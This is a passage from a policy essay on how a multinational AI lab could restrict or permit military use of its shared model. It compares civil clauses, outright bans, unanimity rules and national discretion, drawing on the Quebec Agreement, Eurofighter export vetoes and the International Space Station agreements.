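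Political support for a peaceful-purposes clause can fade within about a decade, as it did in Bremen. The city's university adopted its clause voluntarily in 1986. Disputes about work with arms companies continued, and in 2015 the state wrote the commitment to exclusively peaceful purposes into its higher education law. Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, reports that two opposition parties, the CDU and the FDP, announced on 3 December 2026 that they want to abolish the clause and intend to go to court over it. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed the 2015 law, is now the minister responsible for universities and also wants to abolish the clause.

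DESY, whose partnership with CERN gives it an extra reason to stay civilian, has moved more slowly. In June 2024 its directorate opened a discussion on whether to allow military research, and opponents soon started a petition. According to IMI, a German group that campaigns against militarisation, the directorate proposed deleting the word "civil" from DESY's guiding principles and met strong resistance. In May 2025 Heinemann said that the laboratory was working out whether, and under what conditions, to take on defence projects, and hoped for a decision that year.

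It is unclear whether DESY has since decided. Its undated web page *Mission and guiding principles* still commits the laboratory to research goals that are "peaceful and serve civil society", but the page may predate the debate.

Some institutions have gone against the trend. The Academy of Media Arts in Cologne adopted a civil clause in 2024. ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (July 2026) counted four universities in Hesse with civil clauses, of which only Kassel was considering a change.

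### Did the clauses fall because they cost too much?

Money is part of the explanation. Brosius and colleagues put German universities' income from outside grants at about 11 billion euros, roughly 28 per cent of their funding. These grants usually pay for temporary jobs, so researchers need the next grant to stay employed, and universities favour fields that bring grants in. If more of that money comes from defence, a civil clause will cost universities more every year. In Kassel, the local arms industry is also expanding.

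But Heinemann told CERN Courier that she would probably have opposed defence work 10 or 20 years ago and is now open to it, because Europeans may need to defend themselves. In a white paper of January 2024, the European Commission argued that Europe loses useful results by keeping civilian and defence research programmes apart. It offered three options: to carry on as before, to drop the civilian-only rule in parts of the next research programme, or to create a separate fund for dual-use research. The German research ministry and an official expert commission also called for closer links between civilian and defence research that year. The German universities' association objected that such plans could draw money away from civilian research.

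A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences thought that some civil clauses might violate the constitutional freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal form. Altmann and colleagues answer that researchers aren't free either if a shortage of money pushes them into military work. This concern matters less to a joint lab, because a ban on military use would limit what governments do with a product and leave scientists elsewhere free to study what they like.

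A treaty would be harder to change than the civil clauses, each of which a minister, a state parliament or a university senate could change without asking anyone outside. To change theirs, Kassel needed only a vote in one committee, and Flanders only new guidelines from one minister. If amending the joint lab's founding treaty required every member's consent, as amending ESA's does, a change of government in one country would not be enough to end the ban. The members might still reinterpret the ban, so its wording matters.

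### AI companies that limited military use

AI companies have set similar limits for their own models. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" as forbidden uses. That month The Intercept reported that the company had deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

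In 2018, in response to the protest over Project Maven, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By the end of that year, the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini models to its staff.

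Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon rather than banning military use, but it wanted assurances that nobody would use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier out of defence contracts.

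The government had issued designations under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

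Sahoo and colleagues, who want research institutions to have a veto over harmful uses, offer a small mathematical model of why voluntary limits like these tend to fail. Each institution chooses a level of restraint r, from 0 (it takes any military work) to 1 (it takes none). If r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors, its payoff is

β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr².

The first term in the institution's payoff is the gain from military money, which is larger when competitors turn that money down. The second is the good reputation that restraint brings, and the third is the cost of restraint. The institution does best at a restraint level of r = (γ − βr̄)/2κ, where r̄ is its competitors' restraint, so it holds back less when they hold back more. If every institution does this, they all settle at r = γ/(2κ + β). With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6), that is 0.15, which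 is very little restraint.

These values are illustrative, and rivalry explains less of the result than the argument implies. If military work brought no competitive advantage (β = 0), the institutions would still settle at a restraint level of only 0.25, because the model assumes that restraint has large drawbacks and small benefits. The model also doesn't show that a binding veto would work, because it sets restraint equal to whatever level the veto enforces.

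The model does capture the difference between a company's policy and a treaty. OpenAI could drop its limit by editing a web page, and it had competitors for the same contracts. Members of a joint lab would all bind themselves to the ban, so none would lose out to another member by keeping it. They could still lose out to countries outside the lab, and a treaty among ten states can't prevent that.

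The three companies are therefore poor evidence of how long a treaty would last. They answer to shareholders or investors and sell to governments, whereas a joint lab's members are governments, whose contributions would fund it whether or not it sold to an army. A company's policy is also a promise to the public, which can't take the company to arbitration for breaking it.

The Pentagon refused to accept even two narrow exceptions from a supplier whose products it wanted, and it treated the supplier's control over the model as a danger in itself. A member's defence ministry could object to a joint lab for the same reason if the lab allowed military use but kept the power to refuse particular requests. A complete ban avoids that dispute because no army would come to depend on the model. Governments would instead argue over military use once, during the negotiations, and some would probably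 walk out.

### Leaving the treaty to escape the ban

If members could withdraw from the agreement, a government that regretted the ban would not need to amend it. Under a withdrawal rule like ESA's, a member could give notice, keep its copy of the weights and hand them to its army within two years.

The founders could have the ban bind members even after they leave, just as France will remain bound by ITER's clause after the project closes. The ban would still cover the shared model as it stood when the member left, and everything derived from it. A former member would be free to train a new model from scratch or buy one. The ban would be much easier to enforce if the lab had offered only hosted access, because the lab could close the member's account on the day it left.

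## Requiring unanimous approval for each military use

Founders who can't agree on a ban could instead require unanimous approval, which lets a defence ministry request a use and go ahead if no member state objects. In the ten-state example, the rule, like the ban, covers any use by or for a defence or intelligence body. The ministry now wants a separate, secure installation of the model to summarise intercepted radio traffic.

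### How a request would proceed

The ministry's government should file the request, because the other nine governments need a state they can hold responsible for any breach. The request goes to the lab's council, where each member has one vote. It names the unit that will use the model, the task, who will receive the results, when the use will end, and whether the lab must adapt the model or hand over the weights. It does not need to include any intercepted messages. The lab's engineers could attach a note on what else the installed copy could do, since a copy that summarises radio traffic can also rank targets.

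Each delegate sends the request home for review by several ministries and, in a neutral state, perhaps a parliamentary committee. That takes weeks, so the founding text needs a deadline. The *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (UK government, 2025), a treaty between France, Germany, Spain and Britain, gives a partner two months to object to an arms export. The lab could use the same limit and shorten it to a few days for urgent cases.

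The founders also have to decide whether a government's silence counts as refusal or consent. If it counts as refusal, and each of the other nine governments independently misses one deadline in twenty, all nine answer in time with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. More than a third of requests would then fail even if no government objected. If silence counts as consent, a use might go ahead because a government missed the deadline during an election. Consent is still the better default, since the rule is meant only to find out whether any government objects, and the lab could send a reminder a week before the deadline.

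If a member objects, the ministry can drop the request or change it and file again, for instance with a promise not to use the summaries for air strikes.

### The arithmetic

If each of n members independently approves with probability p, all of them approve with probability pⁿ. The table compares this with a two-thirds rule, under which seven of ten votes are enough.

| Chance that each member agrees | All of 10 agree | All of 23 agree | At least 7 of 10 agree |
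| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.31 | over 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.79 | over 0.99 |

If a lab had 23 members, as ESA does, and each approved nine requests in ten, the lab would approve about one request in eleven. The table slightly understates the chance of approval because the member that files a request will vote for it. In a ten-member lab, only the other nine need persuading, so the chance is 0.39 rather than 0.35.

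The assumption that governments vote independently is a bigger problem. They read the same intelligence, belong to the same alliances and consult each other before a vote. If ten governments that each approve nine requests in ten always voted alike, nine requests in ten would pass under either unanimity or the two-thirds rule. If their objections never coincided, exactly one government would object to each request, so every request would fail under unanimity and pass under the two-thirds rule. With p = 0.9, the share of requests approved unanimously could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

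Average approval rates also mislead when members differ. If nine members approve everything and one neutral member approves one request in ten, the average approval rate is 91 per cent, but the council approves only the 10 per cent of requests that the neutral member accepts.

Bargaining can make approval more or less likely. A doubtful government may accept a request in return for a condition, such as no targeting, or for something unrelated, such as the next data centre. But this gives a government with no real objection a reason to invent one and wait for an offer. Two members with armies can also agree not to object to each other's requests, so that both pass without close scrutiny. A government that expects a refusal won't file a request. The council's records could therefore contain hardly any refusals, whether the rule was blocking many military uses or almost none.

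### The Quebec Agreement

Britain and the United States once required mutual consent to use a weapon they were developing together. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved the agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943, when the United States was paying most of the cost of the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, commits the two countries never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to supervise the work and settle questions of interpretation.

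The consent clause set out no procedure, so the British had to work out how to consent. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how they did so, using British archives. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, the British military representative on the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British atomic project, discussed what form the answer should take. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July according to Hymans, or on 2 July according to Ruane in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*.

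Wilson delivered the consent at the Pentagon on 4 July, twelve days before the first atomic bomb test. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record in one sentence that Britain concurred in using the weapon against Japan, without specifying a city, date or number of bombs. Hymans points out that this blanket consent covered Hiroshima and Nagasaki and would have covered further targets.

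Britain's consent probably changed nothing. By June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own, according to Ruane, and Anderson's officials had learned through a back channel that Washington did not think Roosevelt's promise bound Harry Truman. Ruane thinks the Americans asked for consent more out of diplomatic courtesy than because they recognized a duty to do so.

Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so readily. The British official historians thought the government knew it was too weak to refuse and hoped for atomic cooperation after the war. Others think Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single decision-maker. Churchill refused to inform the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff about the project, and wrote "What can they do about it?" on one of Anderson's pleas to tell more people.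 Anderson had misgivings, as did Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, who suggested to the American war secretary that they give Japan 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

Each member would have one vote on a joint lab's council, which would not normally ask who had cast it. The founders could require a cabinet decision for the most serious uses, such as targeting, but more people would then have to be told about them.

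The clause did not last long after the war. In November 1947 two American senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, discussed it with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Lovett explained that the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals against Britain if the United States used the bomb in Europe. Lovett planned to scrap the clause. Vandenberg said that if the talks failed he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which badly needed the money.

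On 7 January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee adopted a minute that voided the wartime atomic agreements, with a few exceptions. None of the exceptions concerned the use of the bomb (National Security Council, *Staff Study*, 1952). Two weeks later Lovett told a congressional committee that "all embarrassing political provisions" had gone (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, 1948). The State Department's lawyers considered the minute too informal to need the Senate's approval. Britain also gave up most of its idle uranium and was promised shared information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked.

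In December 1950, Attlee tried to recover some of Britain's lost say over use of the bomb, after remarks by Truman had raised fears that the United States might use it in China. Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing a man's word down didn't make it any better (Jessup, 1950, *Memorandum for the Record*). The next day's communiqué stated only Truman's desire to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then had the oral promise removed from the version of the British minutes that the two governments exchanged, although the British kept it in their own files.

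Britain did better where it controlled something the Americans needed. The bombs had been in American hands since 1945, but the Americans also needed bases on British soil. In January 1952 the two governments agreed that American use of these bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision".

This is a single wartime case between two very unequal partners, and nobody knows whether the Americans would have obeyed a British refusal. But it fits the difference between hosted access and copied weights, because once the joint lab has handed over the weights, the other nine members have only a promise to rely on, as Britain did.

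### Export vetoes in joint arms projects

Partners in European arms projects have refused each other much more often. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly build the Eurofighter Typhoon, and each makes parts of it. If one government withholds export licences for its parts, it can hold up a sale that another partner has negotiated.

In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent with Britain to buy 48 Typhoons. That October the German government stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. France and Britain criticised the freeze, as DW reported. Germany blocked the Typhoon sale until January 2024, when its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, dropped the objection, citing Saudi Arabia's help in shooting down missiles fired at Israel. The delay had lasted more than five years, and Saudi Arabia had other sellers to consider. *Saudi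 Arabia’s F-35 option* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country was still looking to expand its fleet, and that the Trump administration had approved it to buy the American F-35.

Germany also held up a sale to Turkey until July 2025. Three months later Turkey ordered 20 Typhoons from Britain for about £8 billion. The deal also allows Qatar and Oman to supply Turkey with some of their own aircraft under a separate contract, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Turkey to buy Eurofighter Typhoon jets from Qatar, waiting for sale contract*. Turkey was waiting for the contract with Qatar in October 2026. In December the manufacturers saw opportunities to sell more than 200 further aircraft (Buckby, 2026, *Sorry, F-35*).

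Germany's vetoes therefore delayed both sales but permanently blocked neither. They also gave other partners a reason to avoid German parts. In early 2019 Tom Enders, then chief executive of Airbus, warned that companies might have to develop "German-free" products. Descôtes (2019), the French ambassador in Berlin, agreed in *Vom „German-free“ zum gegenseitigen Vertrauen* that firms were coming to prefer such products. She argued that this endangered the planned Franco-German tank and fighter aircraft, because the European market alone could not pay for them. A joint lab's larger members could react in the same way, by putting their best engineers to work on a national model that no other member could block.

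France and Germany had tried to limit such vetoes before. Finabel's *Towards a Common EU Arms Export Policy* compares their October 2019 Toulouse deal with the 1972 Debré-Schmidt accord, in which the two governments agreed, with few exceptions, not to block each other's exports of jointly made weapons. In the text that taz made available, a partner may oppose an export only in exceptional cases, if the export compromises that partner's direct interests or national security.

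The Toulouse principles then went into a treaty with Spain. The three governments signed it on 17 September 2021, it took effect on 9 June 2022, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the entry for the agreement in the Dutch government's treaty database (2021). For joint government programmes, the seller must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations begin. A partner then has two months to object. If it does, the governments concerned must hold high-level talks, and the objector must make "every effort to propose alternative solutions".

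Under a separate rule in the treaty, a country must license its parts without delay if they make up less than 20 per cent of the value of another country's finished weapon, again with an exception for its direct interests and security. The rule does not cover machine guns, ammunition, bombs, missiles, tank turrets or fighter engines, among other things. No outside body judges whether an objecting government's case is exceptional, so a determined government can still refuse.

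The Eurofighter disputes did not test the treaty, because Britain joined it only after Germany had withdrawn both objections. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, is not a party to the treaty.

A joint lab could borrow the deadline and the duty to propose alternatives, but the 20 per cent rule would fit it badly. If ten members paid equal shares, each would pay 10 per cent and none would have an ordinary veto. The rule suits a project with two or three large partners and many small suppliers.

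The export treaty also covers only sales to outsiders. The Eurofighter partners don't need each other's permission to fly their own aircraft in combat. British and Italian Typhoons flew over Libya in 2011, although Germany had abstained in the UN Security Council vote and stayed out of the operation. Requiring unanimous approval would therefore give members more control over each other's use of a language model than the four Eurofighter partners among them have over each other's use of the jet.

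### Emergencies

A government under attack can't wait two months for nine others to answer. In 1945, formal consent came 65 days after Wilson's warning, even though only two governments were involved and both wanted to agree.

The founders could write standing consent for self-defence into the treaty, so that a member under armed attack could use the shared model to defend itself without a vote. As with a wartime suspension of the ban, the difficulty is peacetime preparation. Consent that covered preparation would cover nearly everything an army does outside a war, leaving the council little to vote on. If the consent excluded preparation, an attacked member could use the model for defence but would not have been allowed to build the system it needed beforehand.

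A workable compromise would be for the council to vote in peacetime on whether a member may build and test a particular system, and to state in the approval that the member may use it in combat only if attacked. American officials reasoned similarly in the 1952 staff study. They thought a decision to use atomic weapons would more probably follow a period of rising tension than arise without warning, and they wanted departments to reach tentative conclusions in advance.

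Somebody still has to decide whether an attack has happened. Letting the whole council decide would bring back the delay, so the member would have to make the first judgement itself. The council could then have the right to end the standing consent by a two-thirds vote. But governments with doubts would have to collect votes to stop a use, and in a lab of ten, a member with three reliable allies could carry on because their four votes would block a two-thirds majority.

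### Secret plans

A government that requests approval for a military use reveals something about its army's plans to the nine others. For example, a ministry that asks to use the model to summarise radio traffic would reveal that it can intercept that traffic, and perhaps whose it is. One of the nine may be the target or on good terms with it.

The export treaty allows partners to exchange classified information only if they have a bilateral security agreement. A joint lab with ten members would need 45 of these agreements to cover every pair, so it would do better with one common agreement and a small committee of cleared delegates. This would limit leaks, but it wouldn't help a ministry that distrusts one of the delegates' governments.

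Authorising a whole category of uses requires much less disclosure than approving each use separately. The council might authorise all members to summarise intercepted military radio traffic on a separate installation, provided nobody uses the summaries to select targets. A ministry could then start work without naming the country it listens to. Other plausible categories are translation, supply deliveries and searching for flaws in a member's own networks.

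Authorising a category of military uses replaces hundreds of votes with one, and members can negotiate the wording before they vote. It does not in itself make approval more likely, because the council must still pass it without an objection. In return for fewer votes, members agree to uses they will never see, as Churchill did when he approved the use of the atomic bomb against Japan without a named target. Members could ask for a yearly report on how many installations each government runs and for which categories, which would reveal little about any operation.

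### The most reluctant member

Under unanimity, the member most opposed to military work decides for everyone. Supporters can reply that such a state would join only because it has a veto, since a neutral country's parliament might not have funded the model if other members could outvote the country on air strikes. This argument is weaker if the objecting state has other motives, such as protecting its own arms industry or, as Brundage fears, slowing the joint project to help a secret national one. Strong states also dislike the arrangement from the start. The United States, for example, refused to give its partners a veto over its use of the space station.

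Abstention could help a government that dislikes a use but does not want to stop it. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires unanimity for most foreign policy decisions but lets a member state abstain and make a formal declaration. The abstaining state doesn't have to apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the states that abstain in this way make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the Union's population. In February 2022 the Union decided to finance weapons for Ukraine while three neutral members, Austria, Ireland and Malta, abstained.

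If each of the nine other members again dislikes one request in ten, but objects in only a third of those cases and otherwise abstains, the chance that nobody objects rises from 0.39 to 0.74.

The abstaining states paid towards non-lethal aid to Ukraine instead of weapons. A joint lab can't divide the funding for a single shared model as easily. It could charge the requesting member the full cost of the special installation and refund part of the abstaining members' contributions to training. This might satisfy their finance ministers, but not voters who object to having helped at all.

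The founders could also restrict the grounds for an objection, as Sahoo and colleagues do with their thresholds for a veto, and add the appeal procedure from the same paper. An objector would then have to name a listed ground, and an appeal body could overrule an objection that had none. This would make it harder to threaten an objection as a bargaining tactic. But a neutral state that objects because it wants no part in any war would need that ground on the list, and it could then still block every military use.

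Expiry dates make it easier for a cautious government to approve a military use, because it can later refuse to renew its approval. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* runs for 35 years and then ends unless the Council unanimously extends it, by no more than ten years in total. A joint lab could apply the same principle to each approval, with a term of perhaps two years.

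An army whose approval must be renewed unanimously would depend on a system that it might lose at the next vote. If each of nine other members is 98 per cent likely to renew each time, independently of the others, the approval has an 83 per cent chance of surviving one renewal and a 40 per cent chance of surviving five. Few defence ministries would rely heavily on a system with those odds. Members could lower the risk by requiring an objector at renewal to give a year's notice, or by letting an approval continue unless two members object.

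### Relabelling a use to avoid the vote

A unanimity requirement works only if military uses come before the council classified as military. If the founders require unanimity to approve a military use but let a majority, or the lab's director, decide what counts as one, members will try to have their military uses classified as civilian or peaceful.

If each of ten members would independently support a request with probability 0.6, the chance of unanimous approval is 0.006. If six votes are enough to declare the use peaceful, the chance is 0.63. A majority could do so in good faith if it found some truth in the claim that searching networks is protective or that reading intercepted messages prevents wars. ESA's members came to treat defence work as compatible with "exclusively peaceful purposes" without amending their convention.

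General authorisations can also be abused by mislabelling a use. If the council would never approve a ministry's planning tool, the ministry might describe it as logistics, which the members have already authorised. The more categories they approve, the more often disputes will be about which category a use belongs to.

The Quebec Agreement left this question to the Combined Policy Committee, which ran the project and had the power to settle any question about the agreement's interpretation. A minute of the same committee later ended the agreement.

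ITER's treaty closes part of the gap, because the unanimity rule for its policy on peaceful uses also stops a majority from adopting a loose definition of "peaceful" over one member's objection. However, no ITER member needs a vote before it uses the technology. If the Council can't agree on a policy, each government keeps applying its own view of what counts as peaceful until another member complains.

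The joint lab could likewise require unanimity for any decision that a use is not military. This would remove the advantage of relabelling a military use as civilian, but it would also let one member block a hospital's scan reader by claiming that it has military value. The founders would therefore need a default that settles most cases without a vote. They could apply the user test, treating requests from military users as military and all others as civilian unless a member objected. The council could add exempt uses, such as military hospitals, only by unanimity.

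Challenges would go to arbitrators rather than to the council, so that neither a majority nor a single member decided its own case. The lab would delay any special installation until the arbitrators ruled, but would continue the ordinary service that hospitals and translators use. Arbitration is slower than a vote, and the first few rulings would largely settle what the clause means.

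## Leaving military use to each member state

Under national discretion, the defence ministry in the ten-state example files no request. Its own government decides whether each use of the shared model is allowed, and the other nine governments may never learn of it. The International Space Station partners follow a similar rule, which they agreed on in 1988 after a dispute over military use nearly ended the project.

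### The Pentagon changes its mind

In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade and invited friendly countries to join and help pay for it. Canada, Japan and a group of ESA members accepted, and their governments presented it at home as a civil project. Spradling's McGill University thesis, *Military Use of the International Space Station*, gives the fullest account of the quarrel that followed. The US Air Force had sent Spradling to McGill as a student.

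The Pentagon took part in the early design studies for the space station and concluded by mid-1983 that it did not need one. NASA officials repeatedly told Congress this, but they never promised to keep the armed forces out. In March 1984 NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the secretary of state that any paying customer, including the Pentagon, could use the station for peaceful purposes, and that the partners accepted this. Nobody had defined "peaceful", so each government could interpret the word as it liked.

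In December 1986, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* reported that the Defense Department might want to use the $8 billion station after all, for research on Reagan's planned missile defence. A defence official said the station would fly for thirty years or more, and asked whether military and intelligence agencies might find a use for it in that time. The article also cited a trade magazine's report that the United States would postpone the next round of talks until it had a position under which defence use "cannot be vetoed by Europe, Japan or Canada".

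The veto had become urgent because the partners wanted to run the station by consensus, while NASA wanted final authority. According to Spradling, other American agencies joined the review of the drafts because of the deadlock, and the Pentagon feared that NASA was about to sign away its future access.

In early 1987 the United States produced new drafts that let each partner use its share of the station for any purpose, including, for the United States, national security. A partner could object to American military work in its module. The United States could also object to what a partner did in the partner's own module if it thought American security or foreign policy was at stake, but the partners had no matching right over the American module. They also complained that the term "national security" was vague and not limited to research.

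According to Spradling, the space station partners disagreed about who would decide which military uses were allowed. None of them demanded a ban on all military work. Japan, the partner most sensitive about military use, had indicated that small research projects might be acceptable. ESA took a similar view and proposed that the partners classify doubtful uses case by case, by consensus. The Pentagon would not let up to 14 countries review its national security work.

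### The settlement of 1988

By April 1987 the partners were threatening to walk out, and the Pentagon made some concessions. The next draft added "in accordance with international law" to the words "peaceful purposes", moved the mention of national security into a side document, and let each partner judge the uses of its own modules. Spradling thinks the United States conceded little of substance but took an awkward subject out of public view. The governments signed the agreement on 29 September 1988.

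In 1998, when Russia joined, a new space station agreement replaced the earlier one and kept its rule on peaceful use. Under Article 9.3(b), reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), the partner that provides an element "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". But no partner may invoke this to keep another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure, such as electrical power.

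Suppose the US Navy wants to test a sensor on the International Space Station. If NASA puts it in the American laboratory, nobody else has a say, and Europe and Japan cannot withhold electricity to stop the test. If NASA wants to put it in the European laboratory, Europe can refuse. A refusal would have some practical effect, because NASA holds 46.7 per cent of the experiment space there under its 1998 memorandum with ESA, in return for running the station's common services.

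The exception for shared resources probably mattered more to the Pentagon than the rule did. In 1988, "infrastructure" covered nearly everything except the three laboratories and two outside mounting points. Spradling reviewed the Pentagon's proposed experiments and found that most would take place in the infrastructure.

Canada had the weakest position. Its contribution, a robotic servicing system, counted entirely as infrastructure, so it had no module from which it could bar anyone. It settled for better withdrawal terms. If Canada withdraws, Article 27 of the 1988 agreement, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad as *Agreement among the Government of the United States of America* (1989), requires it to hand over the drawings, software and spare parts that the Americans would need to keep the Canadian equipment running. The two governments must then negotiate a withdrawal agreement,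 and if the equipment passes to the United States, Canada must receive adequate compensation from the United States.

The partners exchanged letters alongside the agreement, and Spradling reprints drafts from March 1988. The American letter claims the right to use American modules and shared resources for national security purposes, and leaves the decision on such uses to the United States. The European reply confirms that this "correctly states U.S. rights under the Agreement to decide", but neither accepts nor rejects the American reading of "peaceful". Spradling calls the drafting disingenuous, but it meant a European minister could tell parliament that the government had recognised only America's right to judge.

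The same draft reply adds that Article II of the ESA convention will guide Europe's use of its own modules. ESA now reads that article as allowing defence work, so even with no change to the station agreement, the European laboratory may be open to experiments that governments would have rejected in 1988.

Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), who work at ESA and saw the negotiations at first hand, describe the letters from the European side in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*. In their view, the letters secured a partner's right to keep any experiment it does not consider peaceful out of its laboratory. The governments repeated the exchange in 1998 in almost the same words, with Russia now writing alongside the United States.

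### How much the clause has had to do

The partners seem to have rarely needed Article 9.3(b). Ferrazzani and Farand describe decisions made "without a trace of dispute", though they mean the management of the station in general. In *Military use of the International Space Station*, Petras found that the partners still disagreed about what "peaceful purposes" means on the station, and expected problems as private companies began doing work of military value there.

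A related case arose in 2009, when a Japanese cargo ship delivered HICO, a camera that the US Naval Research Laboratory had built to study coastal waters, and it was installed on the outdoor platform of Japan's laboratory. Japan could have refused it under Article 9.3(b) but accepted it. A year earlier, Japan's parliament had passed a law opening the country's own space programme to defence, after almost four decades of keeping it strictly non-military.

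In July 2022 the Russian space agency published photographs of its three cosmonauts on the International Space Station with the flags of the two Russian-backed separatist regions in eastern Ukraine. NASA rebuked Russia for using the station to support its war. NASA had no further recourse under Article 9.3(b), because Russia decides whether the use of its own modules is peaceful.

This quiet record is weaker evidence for national discretion than it looks, because armies have had little interest in the station. Its orbit suits few military missions, and Spradling cites an estimate that protecting the Pentagon's data on board could cost up to $1 billion. Like the station's partners, a joint lab's members would be giving up their say over military use, but of a tool that armies want much more.

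### One owner for each module

Gantt traces the settlement to ownership. The International Space Station partners could not agree on how much military work "peaceful" allowed, but each partner owned the modules it supplied, so it could apply its own law inside them. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the United States first wanted jurisdiction over the whole station and accepted four separate legal systems only after months of talks.

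The rule was workable because the laboratories are physically separate. A military experiment in the American laboratory takes place outside the European one, in a facility that European taxpayers did not pay for. It uses American crew time and power, drawn from shares that the partners fixed beforehand.

Spradling still doubted that having separate modules would protect the partners' reputations. If the United States set up a military command post in its module, Europe could argue only weakly that the post was in someone else's module, and Canada, which had no module, could not argue even that.

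Every member of a joint lab would be in Canada's position, because its money and engineers would go into one set of weights and it would have no part that it could close to the others. A rule that each member governs its own part therefore could not apply until the founders created such parts.

### What could stand in for a module

The lab could give each member a copy of the weights, which the member could then run and alter in secret and without permission. The copy would soon be outdated, though, and the member would want the lab's next version. If the founders adopted the station's exception for shared resources, members could not withhold that version because they disliked a use. Without the exception, a majority could gradually undermine a use it opposed by withholding new versions.

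A copy also differs from a module in that one careless owner can expose every member's model to theft. Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing them to a foreign intelligence service. Over five years, one site has about a 10 per cent chance of a theft, while ten sites have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one if the risks are independent. Each member's discretion over its own copy therefore includes discretion over how well to guard the other nine members' property.

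A **national derived model** is a version of the shared model that the lab, or the member on the lab's computers, trains further on the member's data. The member alone governs that version, while the shared model stays civilian. The derived model seems more like the member's own, but it keeps most of what the shared model could do and is mostly other people's work. If the shared model cost the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading training run in 2026, and the member spent $5 million on further training, the member's spending would be less than 0.5 per cent of the total. A smaller model that imitates the shared one would be a better candidate. It would be weaker, so its theft would harm the other members less, and the lab could make the same one for every member.

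**A share of hosted computing time** is the closest match to the station's arrangements for power and crew time. Each member would get a fixed allocation to use for whatever it chose. The lab would keep the usual controls of hosted access, and the ministry would still worry that the lab's staff might read its requests. The station agreement lets partners keep their data confidential, and a joint lab could do the same with encryption, but its staff would then not know what members were using the machines for.

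In one variant, the member buys its own computers and installs them on its own premises, and the lab loads the weights in a locked form that the machines can run but the member cannot copy or alter. This would be almost literally a module, a physically separate facility with one owner. It works only if the locks can withstand a government that has physical possession of the machines and plenty of time, and it would be unwise to count on that.

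| What the member controls | What it can do without the others | What the others can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the weights | Run, retrain and alter the model in secret | Withhold later versions, if the treaty lets them |
| A derived model | Use it for its intended task and for much else | Choose which shared model it starts from |
| A share of hosted time | Send any request that the lab's general rules permit | Suspend the account |
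| A locked installation | Run the model privately on its own premises | Stop updates, if the locks hold |

Members could also contribute data centres, as the space partners contributed modules. Each would then decide which requests its machines would serve. Austria could truthfully say that no defence ministry's request ran on Austrian soil, though its money would still have helped train the model that served such requests in France.

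The founders would also have to decide what a member may do for outsiders. On the International Space Station, a partner has discretion over its own use, but under Article 9.3(a) a non-partner may use a laboratory only after the partners have reached consensus. Without such a rule, one member of a joint lab could use the shared model to support an ally's war.

### Galileo: common security, national choice

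Galileo's Public Regulated Service is a restricted, encrypted signal for governments that is harder to jam or fake than the open one. A 2011 decision of the European Parliament and the Council lets each member state that uses the service decide who may use it and for what, including security-related uses, and nobody checks whether those uses are peaceful.

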